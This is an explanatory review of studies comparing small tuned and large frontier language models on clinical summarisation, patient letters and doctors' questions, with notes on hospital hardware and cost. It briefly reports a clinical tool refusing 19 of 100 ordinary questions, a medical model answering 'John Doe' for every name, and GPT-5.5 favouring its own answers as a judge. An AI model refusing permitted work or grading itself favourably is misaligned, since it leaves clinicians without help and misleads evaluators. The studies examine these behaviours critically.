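The study first circulated as *Clinical Text Summarization*, so the weak correlation between automatic scores and physicians' preferences comes from the same experiment. Van Veen and colleagues tested eight models, from FLAN-T5 (2.7B parameters) to GPT-3.5 (which they list at 175B) and GPT-4. The models had to turn the findings of a radiology report into its conclusion, a patient's message into one question of at most 15 words, a hospital progress note into a list of three to seven problems, and a doctor-patient conversation into an assessment and plan.

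The researchers tuned open models with QLoRA on one graphics card. For the other method, a program searched the training set for the cases most similar to the one at hand and added them to the prompt, starting with one example and doubling the number until the prompts reached the model's length limit.

Larger and newer open models didn't reliably do better, and neither did medically trained ones, as the comparison of Med-Alpaca with Alpaca showed. FLAN-T5 beat the newer FLAN-UL2, which has 20B parameters, and also beat Llama 2 when the researchers tuned both on chest X-ray reports. FLAN-T5 did well on short texts, though. It accepts only 512 tokens at a time, while the progress notes averaged about 1,000 and the conversations about 1,500.

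For the better open models, tuning usually beat a single example in the prompt. With enough examples, most models outperformed the tuned FLAN-T5, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were far ahead. The best system was GPT-4 with as many examples as would fit. Its size may be one reason, but it could also take in 32,768 tokens, compared with 4,096 for Llama 2, so its prompts held many more solved cases. The researchers couldn't tune GPT-4, so the four-cell comparison has no result for a large tuned model.

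Prompt wording also mattered a good deal. GPT-3.5 had a ROUGE-L of 35.5 on chest X-ray reports when the prompt described it as a medical professional, 34.3 when the prompt gave it no role and 27.8 when the prompt described it as a wizard in Middle Earth.

Ten physicians compared GPT-4's summaries with ones written by experts. Five radiologists each read the same 100 radiology reports, and five hospital physicians each read 100 patient questions and 100 progress notes. For each pair of summaries, they marked on a five-point scale which one captured more of the important information, which contained less false information and which contained less unimportant information. They rated the two summaries equal 45% of the time, preferred GPT-4's 36% of the time and the expert's 19%.

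GPT-4's summaries were more complete than the experts' on all three tasks, at about the same length. GPT-4 invented information in 5% of cases, compared with 12% for the experts. The physicians found its summaries more concise on patient questions and progress notes but not on radiology reports, possibly because the radiology prompt asked only for "minimal text" while the other two set a length.

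In one problem list, the medical expert included a urinary tract infection that the patient didn't have, and a physician reading it blamed the model. In another case, GPT-4 kept a patient's phrase "diabetes and neuropathy", while the expert wrote "diabetic neuropathy", inferring that the diabetes had caused the nerve damage. Readers sometimes liked the model's literal wording and sometimes didn't.

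The physicians did not judge any output from a small model, so GPT-4's lead over FLAN-T5 and Llama 2 rests on automatic scores, which predicted the physicians' preferences poorly. The researchers also left writing an assessment and plan from a conversation out of the physicians' test, because the transcripts were too long to read in bulk. Of the four tasks, this was the closest to a mixed medical task.

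### An 8B medical model against GPT-4o

John Snow Labs, a company that makes language software for health care, later ran a blinded test of its own small, tuned medical model (8B) against GPT-4o, a large untuned model. Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*.

Physicians wrote 500 new test cases, so the cases could not have been in either model's training data. There were about 125 cases for each of four tasks: summarising a patient's case, answering a question from a clinical note, answering a question about a research text, and answering a general medical question with no text supplied. Doctors saw the two models' answers in random order and could choose one, call them equal or reject both.

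| What the doctors judged | Preferred the 8B model | Preferred GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: factual accuracy | 47% | 25% |
| Summaries: clinical relevance | 48% | 25% |
| Summaries: conciseness | 42% | 25% |
| Answers from a clinical note: factual accuracy | 35% | 24% |

On research texts, the 8B model also beat GPT-4o by a wide margin in factual accuracy, while the doctors often found the two models' answers equally relevant. On general questions without a text, its lead in accuracy fell to 5 points and it didn't beat GPT-4o on relevance. These results roughly fit the theory of recall and copying.

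If each of the 125 or so summaries got one verdict, the doctors chose the 8B model about 59 times and GPT-4o about 31 times. A split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if the models were equally good. For answers from clinical notes, the counts are about 44 and 30, a split that would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The preference for the 8B model is therefore probably real in summarisation but may be due to chance for clinical notes.

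The doctors agreed poorly with one another, though. Three of them judged a shared set of cases, and for factual accuracy the intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, was between −0.10 and 0.14 for a single rater, depending on the formula. When they judged the same cases again two weeks later, they changed about 17% of their verdicts. Random disagreement pushes preferences towards a tie, so it can't produce a 22-point lead by itself, but a shared liking for one model's style could. The doctors agreed best on conciseness, and Kocaman and colleagues acknowledge that the company's models may have an advantage on that measure because they were trained for brevity.

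The company built the model, designed the test and hired the doctors who prepared the cases and rated the answers. Kocaman and colleagues call these doctors employees in one passage and outside contractors in another, and add that they had worked with the company before. The raters may well have been fair, but a hospital should want an independent group to repeat the test before relying on it. (Clinicians in Lausanne have rated small models for a hospital with nothing to sell, but without a frontier model alongside.)

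GPT-4o was also an old model by the time the article appeared in December 2025. OpenAI had released it in May 2024, and GPT-5 had been out for four months.

John Snow Labs also entered a 70B medical model. A blinded comparison of the 8B and 70B versions would come much closer to isolating the effect of size. The main article reports how consistently the doctors judged that pair, but not which model they preferred.

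### Frontier models against doctors' reference tools

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI answer clinicians' questions using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from material found by searching medical sources. Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and others at NYU Langone, the hospital group that built Lang1, compared these tools with frontier models in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026).

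The paper grew out of a preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which had no human raters. The preprint used 500 questions from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Physicians wrote grading criteria for each HealthBench conversation, and a model's score is the share of the available points it earns.

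The NYU researchers added a third test after the journal's editors asked for ratings by blinded clinicians. They took 100 questions that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's secure version of GPT during routine work. Six systems answered them: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, the two clinical tools and Google's AI Overview, the automatic answer in Google Search. Twelve US physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, and three physicians rated each answer.

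The physicians' ratings below come from the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), which contains the reviewers' comments and the researchers' replies. The other scores come from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Physicians' rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | Above 89.6% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
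| Claude Opus 4.6 | Above 89.6% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

Google's AI Overview, which costs nothing and appears without asking, got 3.27 from the physicians, about the same as the clinical tools.

The physicians agreed only weakly on single answers. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.10 to 0.20, although two physicians seldom differed by more than one point. Their averages were much more consistent, and all 12 ranked the three general models above the two clinical tools. The physicians flagged no system significantly more often than the others for harmful or invented content.

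Medical knowledge doesn't seem to be the main reason the clinical tools lost. OpenEvidence's lowest score was for clarity, at 2.84. If its overall rating is the plain average of the four scales, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three, so clarity accounts for roughly half of the gap between it and Claude. The NYU researchers also categorised the notes that physicians had attached to low scores. Physicians reported a factual error in four notes on OpenEvidence and three each on GPT-5.2 and Claude. But they called the answer disorganised in 13 notes on OpenEvidence, one on GPT-5.2 and three on Claude, and said it left out safety information in 12 notes on OpenEvidence and four on each of the other two. Notes were optional and the researchers devised the categories afterwards, so these counts are only a rough guide.

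UpToDate refused to answer 19 of the 100 questions, while the three general models refused one to three each. Its low average could come largely from those refusals, depending on how the raters scored them. If each refusal got the minimum of 1 on every scale, UpToDate's remaining answers would average about 3.68, level with the general models. If the average leaves refusals out, its answers were weaker. A refusal isn't always a fault in a reference tool, since a doctor who gets no answer can look elsewhere.

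### Why this isn't a test of size

Some press reports presented the result as one about model size. The headline of Dennstädt's *Medicine*, an article for the German news site heise, describes the clinical tools as "specialized small language models". Neither company has published its model's parameter count, so the tools may run on small models or on very large ones with a medical search engine attached. The parameter counts of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are also undisclosed.

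The NYU researchers went further in the same direction than their data support. They suggested that "scale", among other things, may matter more than medical specialisation for some tasks, but conceded that they couldn't explain the gap with any certainty because the tools' architecture is unknown. They compared finished products, each combining a model with its own search, instructions and page layout. That comparison can help a clinic decide what to subscribe to, but it doesn't correspond to any row of the four-cell comparison.

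It also doesn't conflict with Lang1's success, although the NYU researchers cite the Lang1 paper as an opposing view. Lang1 predicted outcomes that depend on one hospital's patients and insurers. Most questions doctors ask a reference tool have the same answer everywhere, and frontier models are trained on text that covers them.

### The dispute over the NYU study

The reviewers mainly worried that the general models had already seen MedQA and HealthBench, which are both on the internet, and that training on the answers would make their scores too high. Vishwanath and colleagues replied that the 100 clinicians' questions had never been public and gave the same ranking of the two groups. They rightly agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence.

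Another reason to prefer the physicians' ratings is that theirs was the only test in which all the systems answered at about the same date. The researchers updated the general models to February 2026 versions for all three tests, but they had collected the clinical tools' MedQA and HealthBench answers in September and November 2025. The tools' MedQA scores are identical in the preprint and the published paper.

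The choice of judges was also a problem. In the preprint, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 alone graded the HealthBench answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5 won. After a reviewer objected, the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three models that were competing. OpenEvidence's score fell from 74.3% to 62.6% and UpToDate's from 75.2% to 61.3%. The tools' answers were apparently unchanged, so the new grading probably caused both drops. The general models stayed well ahead under both methods, but the size of their lead means little. One reviewer remained unhappy after the revision and wrote that "we are being played by the tech companies".

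The NYU researchers also accessed the systems differently. They sent questions to the general models through an API, a direct connection for programs, but typed them by hand into the clinical tools' web pages, which can add hidden instructions or cut answers short. The researchers replied that the tools offered no public API. The same reviewer suggested matching the length or format of the answers, but the researchers refused because layout and length are part of what a doctor gets from a product. That is a fair defence of a product test, but leaving the answers unmatched makes the result even less informative about the underlying models.

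*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that after the study's publication, OpenEvidence publicly alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws" and asked the journal to retract the paper. The company said the researchers had asked for an API to power a competing product at NYU, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as the journal's rules required. The interests Oermann lists in the preprint include consulting for Google, which made the model that physicians rated highest.

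Even if OpenEvidence is right about the researchers' motive, it couldn't easily have affected the ratings, because the 12 physicians didn't know which system had written which answer. It could have influenced the choice of questions and the study design. UpToDate made a more useful complaint, that the sample was limited and impossible to reproduce. The researchers had published their rating form and some sample questions, but not the full set.

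Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that general models have an advantage in such ratings because they are more fluent and conversational. OpenEvidence's low clarity score fits that explanation. This advantage would be useful in a patient letter, where clear writing is part of the job, but might matter little to a doctor checking a dose.

### A rematch with OpenEvidence's own users

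A few weeks after the NYU paper, a larger blinded study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. In it, 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Physicians had typed the 620 questions into OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. The study matched questions to each rater's specialty, which the NYU study had not done.

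The main score is the win difference, the share of comparisons a system wins minus the share it loses, with ties counting for neither. OpenEvidence scored +24.7 for accuracy, so it won about 25 more comparisons than it lost in every 100. It led on all five criteria the physicians judged, and its widest margin was +38.8, for source quality.

| System | Accuracy, all comparisons | When its answer was the longer one | When its answer was the shorter one |
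|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +35.9 | +17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | +7.1 | −20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +6.1 | −25.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | +2.1 | −23.2 |

The first column covers physicians who saw plain text, and the other two also include those who saw citations. Every system did better when its answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, so brevity probably explains part of its poor result. OpenEvidence led whether its answer was longer or shorter, so length can't explain its win.

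The concern about OpenEvidence's involvement is harder to dismiss. The company helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the participants. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 149 (1.2%) finished the survey. About half of these raters already had OpenEvidence accounts. Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with the company, fixed their analysis in advance and didn't know which system was which while analysing the results. Among raters without accounts, OpenEvidence still led on accuracy by 22.6 points, compared with 33.8 among its users.

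In each study, the kind of system that doctors had originally asked performed best. The NYU study used questions doctors had asked a GPT service, and general models won. Feng and colleagues used questions doctors had asked OpenEvidence, and OpenEvidence won. Doctors may well ask different tools different questions. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston teaching and research centre, told Spichak that OpenEvidence is better for a simple lookup, such as a drug dose, and a general model is better for a second opinion on a tricky case.

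The two studies also had conflicting results on HealthBench. In the NYU study, the panel of language models scored OpenEvidence 25 points below GPT-5.2. Feng and colleagues gave their physicians 187 HealthBench questions, and the physicians preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy by 14.1 points. The difference in judging may explain this, since the panel marked against fixed criteria while the physicians compared two answers side by side. But the studies also used different question samples, different model versions and different ways of accessing OpenEvidence.

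Feng and colleagues had the three general models judge the same pairs the physicians had seen. The model judges mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but ranked the other systems differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated negatively with the physicians' (−0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1). Gemini's correlation was 0.47 and Claude's was 0.27. Pooling the three judges didn't improve agreement with the physicians.

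Feng and colleagues removed requests for summaries, documentation and translation before sampling, which is the most important detail of their study for this report's question. Neither they nor the NYU researchers set out to test patient letters or discharge summaries, so a hospital can't infer from either study which system would write better letters.

MedQA, at least, is no longer useful for settling which model is better. According to TechTarget, OpenEvidence's newer model answered all 660 questions in a MedQA set correctly, while Claude Fable 5 missed two (99.7%) and GPT-5.6 Sol missed six (99.1%).

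### NOHARM: what a plan leaves out

A third comparison, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), examines what would happen to a patient whose doctor followed a system's advice exactly. It uses 100 real requests for advice that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, altered to protect the patients. Each case has ten variants in which irrelevant details change. The systems write an assessment and plan, which requires medical knowledge, argument and some summarising, but no rewriting for a lay reader.

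The researchers listed actions a doctor might take in each case, 4,249 in total, and three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could cause severe harm. The score combines precision (how many of the system's recommendations were appropriate) with recall (how many of the appropriate actions it included). A severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one, and a moderate error counts eight times as much as a mild one.

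A language model matches each plan to the list, so clinicians set the standard but didn't read most of the answers. On a sample of 1,410 judgements, the model agreed with physicians (kappa 0.80) about as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.78).

In the December 2025 version, a medical system beat the best general model, though one *Nature Medicine* reviewer called the margin "very narrow". The 2026 version tests four clinical tools, all using retrieval, and 20 recent general or open medical models. The clinical tools made the fewest severe errors and as a group outscored the four best general models. The best system made a potentially severe error in 2.9% of cases, and the worst in 24.6%. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

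More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Many of the missing items were patient advice and follow-up, the kind of content a patient letter is meant to convey. The grading program often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it.

Much of the clinical tools' lead seems to come from their built-in instructions. When Wu and colleagues added a prompt asking for a complete plan, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse. The clinical tools stayed ahead under every prompt, but a hospital that compared systems using one question with no added instructions would overstate the difference. The clinical tools also performed better when irrelevant details in a case changed.

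The NOHARM team also has some direct evidence on the complaint about web pages. They got API access to the clinical tools by asking the companies, then typed the base cases into several products by hand. Every product tested both ways scored lower when the cases were typed by hand. The two rounds of testing were up to two months apart, so product updates may explain some of the difference, but the result suggests that the NYU study's method put OpenEvidence and UpToDate at a disadvantage.

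In a side experiment, Wu and colleagues tuned MedGemma 1.5 4B with LoRA on the 30% of cases they had made public, to find out what cheating would look like. The tuned model scored almost perfectly on those cases and far lower on the hidden ones. Evidently, a 4B model can memorise a specialist's plans for the cases it was trained on without learning to write plans for new patients.

The team also ran a randomised study in which 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for six cases each, two with ordinary resources, two with a GPT-5.4 chat window and two with any tool they liked. The physicians scored higher when they could use AI, but still lower than frontier models working alone. The chat records show that GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate action that the physician left out of the plan. If the physicians had added all of its suggestions to their own, the combined plans would have outscored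 both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's contributions.

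## Tests on hospital records and in hospital use

In most of those blinded studies, doctors judged answers to fairly short questions. Hospital records are longer, full of local shorthand and often in a language other than English, and privacy rules may limit which computers can process them. A few hospitals have tested models under these conditions or put one into daily use. Most used a single model, or several of similar size, so their results are better evidence of whether a model is usable than of whether a larger one would do better.

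### Six small models in Lausanne

Xu and colleagues gave six open models French-language records from Lausanne University Hospital, with no tuning and no examples in the prompt. Four were general models: Mistral Small (24B), Phi-4 (14B), Falcon3 (10B) and Llama 3.1 (8B). The other two, from the Meditron3 family, were medically adapted versions of Phi-4 and Llama 3.1.

| Model | Finding a planted fact (F1) | Finding identifying details (F1) | Finding drug side effects (F1) | Summaries (penalised ROUGE) | Translations with inventions |
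|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 99.7% | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.156 | 0 of 20 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92.8% | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.141 | 2 of 20 |
| Meditron3-Phi4 14B | 76.0% | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.114 | 11 of 20 |
| Falcon3 10B | 97.7% | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.107 | 1 of 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.8% | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.169 | 1 of 20 |
| Meditron3 8B | 88.7% | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.144 | 2 of 20 |

The planted-fact test used 500 discharge letters of 1,000 to 3,000 words, half of which had two sentences hidden in them, "The dinosaur is called Jackson" and "Jackson is purple". The models had to give the dinosaur's colour, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever missed it. But a purple dinosaur stands out in a discharge letter far more than a changed dose does, so the test mainly shows that an 8B model can search a long letter and connect two sentences in it.

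Finding side effects takes more medical knowledge. The models read 400 letters from the cancer department and looked for side effects of immunotherapy, such as colitis or an inflamed thyroid. The two 8B models came last, as the theory of recall would predict, but the 14B Phi-4 beat the 24B Mistral. The error ranges are also wide, at 0.25 to 0.42 for Phi-4 and 0.12 to 0.26 for Llama, so this is only weak evidence that size helps.

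To find identifying details such as names, dates and phone numbers, the study includes a tuned RoBERTa, an older and much smaller kind of model that labels text but can't write it. After training on 3,010 annotated French documents from the hospital, it scored 0.94, while the best untuned models scored 0.34.

The true gap is probably somewhat narrower. Averaging the scores for the seven kinds of detail gives 0.90 for RoBERTa and 0.39 for Phi-4, so the published overall figures seem to have been calculated with different formulas. RoBERTa's training documents and the 3,687 test documents also come from the same earlier project. It is unclear from the article whether they overlap, which would inflate RoBERTa's scores.

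Five of the six untuned models scored zero on names. A 14B model can surely recognise a name, so these models probably failed to follow the instructions. Meditron3 8B answered "John Doe" for every document, which Xu and colleagues suspect is a side effect of safety training. They expect a few solved examples in the prompt would help a good deal. The tuned small model's wide lead on this narrow labelling task still fits the Italian results.

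### Why the summary scores are hard to read

The 8B Llama also came first on summaries. Each model had to condense 40 discharge letters to about 300 words, and the score was roughly ROUGE multiplied by a penalty for excess length. Before the penalty, Llama and the 24B Mistral were almost level, at 0.180 and 0.184. Mistral's summaries averaged 391 words and Llama's 316, so Llama won by keeping closer to the requested length. The difference between their final scores is well within the margin of error.

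Xu and colleagues conclude from the low scores that all six models summarise poorly. That may be too harsh, because the article doesn't say which text served as the reference and mentions no doctor-written summaries for this task. If the reference was the letter itself, ROUGE measured how much of the letter each summary repeated. A 300-word summary can repeat at most a fifth of a 1,500-word letter, so even a perfect one would score no more than 0.2.

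The clinicians' ratings are better evidence, though they cover only 20 letters, translated from French into English. The four clinicians found invented content in 11 of Meditron3-Phi4's translations and in two by Phi-4, its general version. Xu and colleagues attribute the medical model's poor translations to its extra training, which cut outputs off at 1,000 tokens. The ratings again conflicted with the automatic scores. Phi-4 scored highest for similarity of meaning, but the clinicians rated it only neutral and were satisfied with Mistral Small, Falcon3 and Llama.

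### Patient notes from 14 letters

The Lausanne task closest to Mr Smith's note used 14 letters from the internal medicine department. Each model rewrote every letter for the patient, and two French-speaking clinicians rated the 84 resulting notes on scales from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied).

The clinicians were very satisfied with the ethics of every model's notes, meaning that the notes showed no bias. They rated the notes between neutral and satisfied on diagnostic accuracy, completeness, safety and privacy, and below neutral on the treatment plan, instructions to the patient, structure and overall quality. They were dissatisfied with the readability and very dissatisfied with the tone. On a French readability index, no model's notes were easier to read than the original letters, and some were harder.

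The models failed worst at rewriting, the skill that should depend least on size according to the theory. But that prediction was about a tuned 8B model, and Xu and colleagues tuned none of the six. Their result is a good reason not to use a small model for patient letters without tuning it. The medically trained Meditron3 models did worse than the others here too, so medical training didn't help.

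Xu and colleagues think a larger model would have done better. They note that earlier studies got readable patient texts from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and suggest that the scale of such models is probably critical for rewriting. But those studies used different letters, prompts and raters than the Lausanne experiment. The Lausanne experiment had no model above 24B parameters and no tuned model that can generate text, so it covers only small untuned models, one of the four combinations of size and tuning.

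The prompt may also be partly to blame. The researchers wrote it in English, asked for French notes, and gave no examples. A hospital would normally adjust the prompt after reading the first few notes, especially if the tone was wrong.

In the last task, the models suggested diagnoses and treatments for ten neurology patients from their notes and test results. Three clinicians rated the answers, and no model reached "satisfied" on any criterion. The only significant difference was that the treatments suggested by the 24B Mistral were more accurate than those suggested by Meditron3 8B. With ten patients, the test could detect only very large differences, so it can't rule out a moderate advantage for the bigger models.

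The newest of the six models dates from January 2025, and small models have improved a lot on medical exams since then. The study also left out mixture-of-experts models and MedGemma.

### A stronger model on the same emergency notes

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), compared GPT-3.5 with the stronger GPT-4. The June 2023 versions of both models summarised the doctor's notes from the same 100 emergency visits. Two emergency medicine residents then checked each summary against the note.

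| Summaries with | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No errors at all | 10% | 33% |
| At least one inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| At least one hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| At least one omission | 50% | 47% |
| Median length | 370 words | 235 words |

GPT-4 wrote more than three times as many error-free summaries as GPT-3.5, a difference too large to be due to chance, because it made fewer wrong and invented statements. GPT-3.5 made a mistake about the patient's past illnesses in 10% of summaries and GPT-4 in 1%. The two models left things out about equally often, although GPT-4 used about a third fewer words.

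This difference is larger than the one between small and large models on the MIMIC-IV benchmark, perhaps because the residents looked for wrong facts, which barely affect that benchmark's scores. It also suggests that copying from a supplied note is harder for weaker models than the near-ties on news articles imply.

The study's method made both models look worse than they would in use. Software had removed identifying details from the notes, and it sometimes removed medical words too. GPT-4 guessed at the missing text 15 times. Many of its other inventions were ordinary follow-up advice that suited the patient but wasn't in the note. Excluding these errors, 47% of GPT-4's summaries were error-free. There is no matching figure for GPT-3.5, so it is unknown how much of the difference between the models would remain.

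The most dangerous error in the set was one of these guesses. GPT-4 filled a gap by attributing a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke, when the real diagnosis was a migraine. An emergency physician scored the potential harm of GPT-4's errors but not of GPT-3.5's, so the study can't show whether GPT-4's errors were also less harmful.

It is unclear how much of this difference comes from size, because GPT-4's parameter count is undisclosed and the two models also differ in training. They share a maker and a release month, so the comparison is cleaner than one between, say, Llama and GPT-4, but it tests a stronger model against a weaker one, which is not strictly a test of size.

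GPT-3.5 could handle only 4,096 tokens, including both the prompt and the answer, so the researchers left out notes of 3,500 tokens or more. This may have understated GPT-4's advantage if a larger model's lead grows with the length of the record.

### What hospitals chose for discharge summaries in 2026

Three more recent studies of discharge summaries each used one company model. They are useful here mainly for which model the researchers picked.

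A team at Imperial College London used GPT-4 in its pilot, *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*. Doctors were willing to sign eight of the nine test summaries, five of them after minor changes. For the main study, the team used GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model than GPT-4o. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* reports that twelve doctors, who didn't know which summaries came from the model, approved 92% of GPT-4o mini's drafts with at most minor changes, compared with 70% of the summaries that clinicians had written.

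The 92% and the pilot's eight out of nine (89%) don't show that the cheap model is as good as GPT-4. Nine summaries are far too few to compare two models, and the cases weren't comparable. Doctors had chosen the pilot's patients for variety, and those patients stayed 15 days on average. The median stay in the main study was three days, according to Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*.

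The main study shows that a hospital may not need the strongest model to improve on its doctors' summaries. Doctors write many of these in a hurry, and 30% of them were judged to need more than small changes before they were ready to sign.

Spangler (2026), in *Study*, a report for the newspaper Newsday, says that researchers at Stony Brook University in New York tested a more expensive model, GPT-5.2, on 60 cases with longer and more complicated stays. Physicians preferred its summaries to the doctors' own 95% of the time. At Stanford, 11 hospital doctors spent ten weeks working with a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

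If larger models are better at deciding what matters in a long record, it would be sensible to use a cheap model for short stays and a frontier model for long ones. Testing this would require running both models on both short and long stays, which neither team reports doing.

### A 235B model on a hospital's own servers

All these American and British studies used company models in secure environments. Lausanne's rules forbade that, and its researchers took "local" to mean models with 24 billion parameters or fewer. A university hospital in Brussels also preferred to keep data in house but reached a very different answer.

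*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how Saint-Luc, the teaching hospital of the Université catholique de Louvain, installed Qwen3-235B, an open mixture-of-experts model with 235B parameters, about 22B of them active. The model runs on the hospital's own server, and no patient data leave the hospital. Doctors type a question inside the patient record, and the software adds the patient's allergies, medicines and illnesses to the prompt, along with up to 20 documents from the record, as long as these don't exceed 50,000 characters.

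Saint-Luc began with a one-month pilot. Of the 28 doctors who took part, 18 used the assistant daily and five stopped using it after trying it. The hospital then opened it to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people started 14,910 conversations, and a little over half of these users used the assistant at least once a week.

| First request in a conversation | Share of conversations |
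|---|---|
| Finding specific information | 36.8% |
| Summarising | 26.5% |
| Writing notes | 20.7% |
| Help with clinical decisions | 11.0% |
| Other, such as translation | 5.0% |

These numbers show that a hospital can run a very large model on its own premises and that staff will keep using it, but not that its answers were good. Griot and colleagues chose not to measure time saved or effects on patients. Users rated fewer than 1% of the answers, 90 positively and 100 negatively. People who bother to rate an answer are often annoyed by it, so the near-even split is weak evidence about the quality of the rest.

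Omissions were the most common specific complaint in the pilot's comments. In one case, the model found the right data for a bleeding-risk score but misunderstood several of the score's components, so even a model with 235B parameters can lack the medical knowledge to interpret a fact it has copied correctly. In the only reported hallucination, the model wrote that doctors were considering palliative care. The doctor who reported it said this was true but not yet in the record. Dua and colleagues found facts of this kind in doctors' summaries but not in the notes.

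Nobody commented on the notes that the model drafted during the pilot, so the study has no evidence on the quality of the model's writing. The study also didn't compare the model with a smaller one. Griot and colleagues say that smaller models now perform comparably on many search and summarising tasks, but they cite other work and didn't test this at Saint-Luc.

### How much memory each size needs

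Whether a hospital can follow Saint-Luc depends first on memory. The basic sum is

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 8 billion parameters (8B) needs 16 gigabytes (GB) at the usual two bytes per parameter. Compressing it to one byte or half a byte per parameter cuts this to 8 GB or 4 GB.

| | 8B | 70B | 235B, with 22B active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at two bytes | 16 GB | 140 GB | 470 GB |
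| Weights at one byte | 8 GB | 70 GB | 235 GB |
| Weights at half a byte | 4 GB | 35 GB | 118 GB |
| Weights read per token, at one byte | 8 GB | 70 GB | 22 GB |

The computer in Lausanne had three 24 GB graphics cards, 72 GB in total. Mistral Small's 24 billion parameters take up 48 GB in the usual two-byte format, so the model should have fit easily. But the cards were too old for that format, so the software expanded every parameter to four bytes, which doubled the model to 96 GB. Part of it had to go in the computer's ordinary memory, which works but is much slower.

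A 70B model compressed to half a byte per weight takes 35 GB, less than half of Lausanne's total memory. Xu and colleagues left out compressed 70B models because compression can itself change a model's performance, which would have confounded the comparison. That is reasonable for a controlled experiment, but a hospital choosing a product should also test the compressed 70B model if its cards can run the compressed format.

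An uncompressed 70B model needs a server, but not an unusual one. *Automated Esophageal Cancer Staging From Free-Text Radiology Reports* describes a hospital that ran 70B and 72B models on eight NVIDIA A30 cards inside its own secure network. The cards have 24 GB of memory each, or 192 GB in total, and a 72B model takes up 144 GB.

The spare memory matters because the model also has to store a set of numbers for every token it is working on, about 0.33 megabytes per token for Llama 3.1 70B. A prompt with Saint-Luc's full 50,000 characters of documents is about 12,500 tokens, so each request takes about 4 GB on top of the weights. If fifty doctors sent such requests at once, the requests would need about 200 GB, which is more than the weights take up. With the 8B model they would need about 80 GB. A hospital that writes patient letters one after another can ignore this, since it never has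 more than one request in memory.

### Speed and cost

Speed depends largely on how many weights the machine has to read for each token. Qwen3-235B needs less than a third as many as a 70B model, so it can generate text faster on the same hardware if there is enough memory for it.

Running out of graphics memory slows a model far more than being larger does. At the speeds in the MIMIC-IV benchmark, a hospital that discharges 100 patients a day would need about 8 minutes of computing to write the day's letters with the 8B Llama, 38 minutes with the 70B on a rented machine, and 19 hours with the 70B on a graphics card with too little memory for it.

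Saint-Luc's server can handle about two requests a second. In normal use it received about 128 messages a day, less than a thousandth of its capacity, although most arrived in working hours. It has eight NVIDIA H200 cards and cost $400,000, which Griot and colleagues admit is more than most hospitals can spend. The hospital also uses the server for research and for assigning diagnosis codes.

If the server lasts five years and its full price is assigned to the assistant, each conversation would cost a little over two dollars, before electricity and staff. Griot and colleagues put the hardware for a smaller model at under $50,000, or less than 30 cents a conversation on the same assumptions. Sharing the more expensive server among more tasks would narrow the difference, because it is idle for most of the day.

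Tuning a model is more demanding than running one, but Griot and colleagues say their server can tune small and medium-sized models, and the New York team that built Lang1 tuned a 70B model with LoRA. A hospital with a machine like Saint-Luc's could therefore probably run the whole four-cell comparison on its own letters, using an 8B and a 70B model from the same family.
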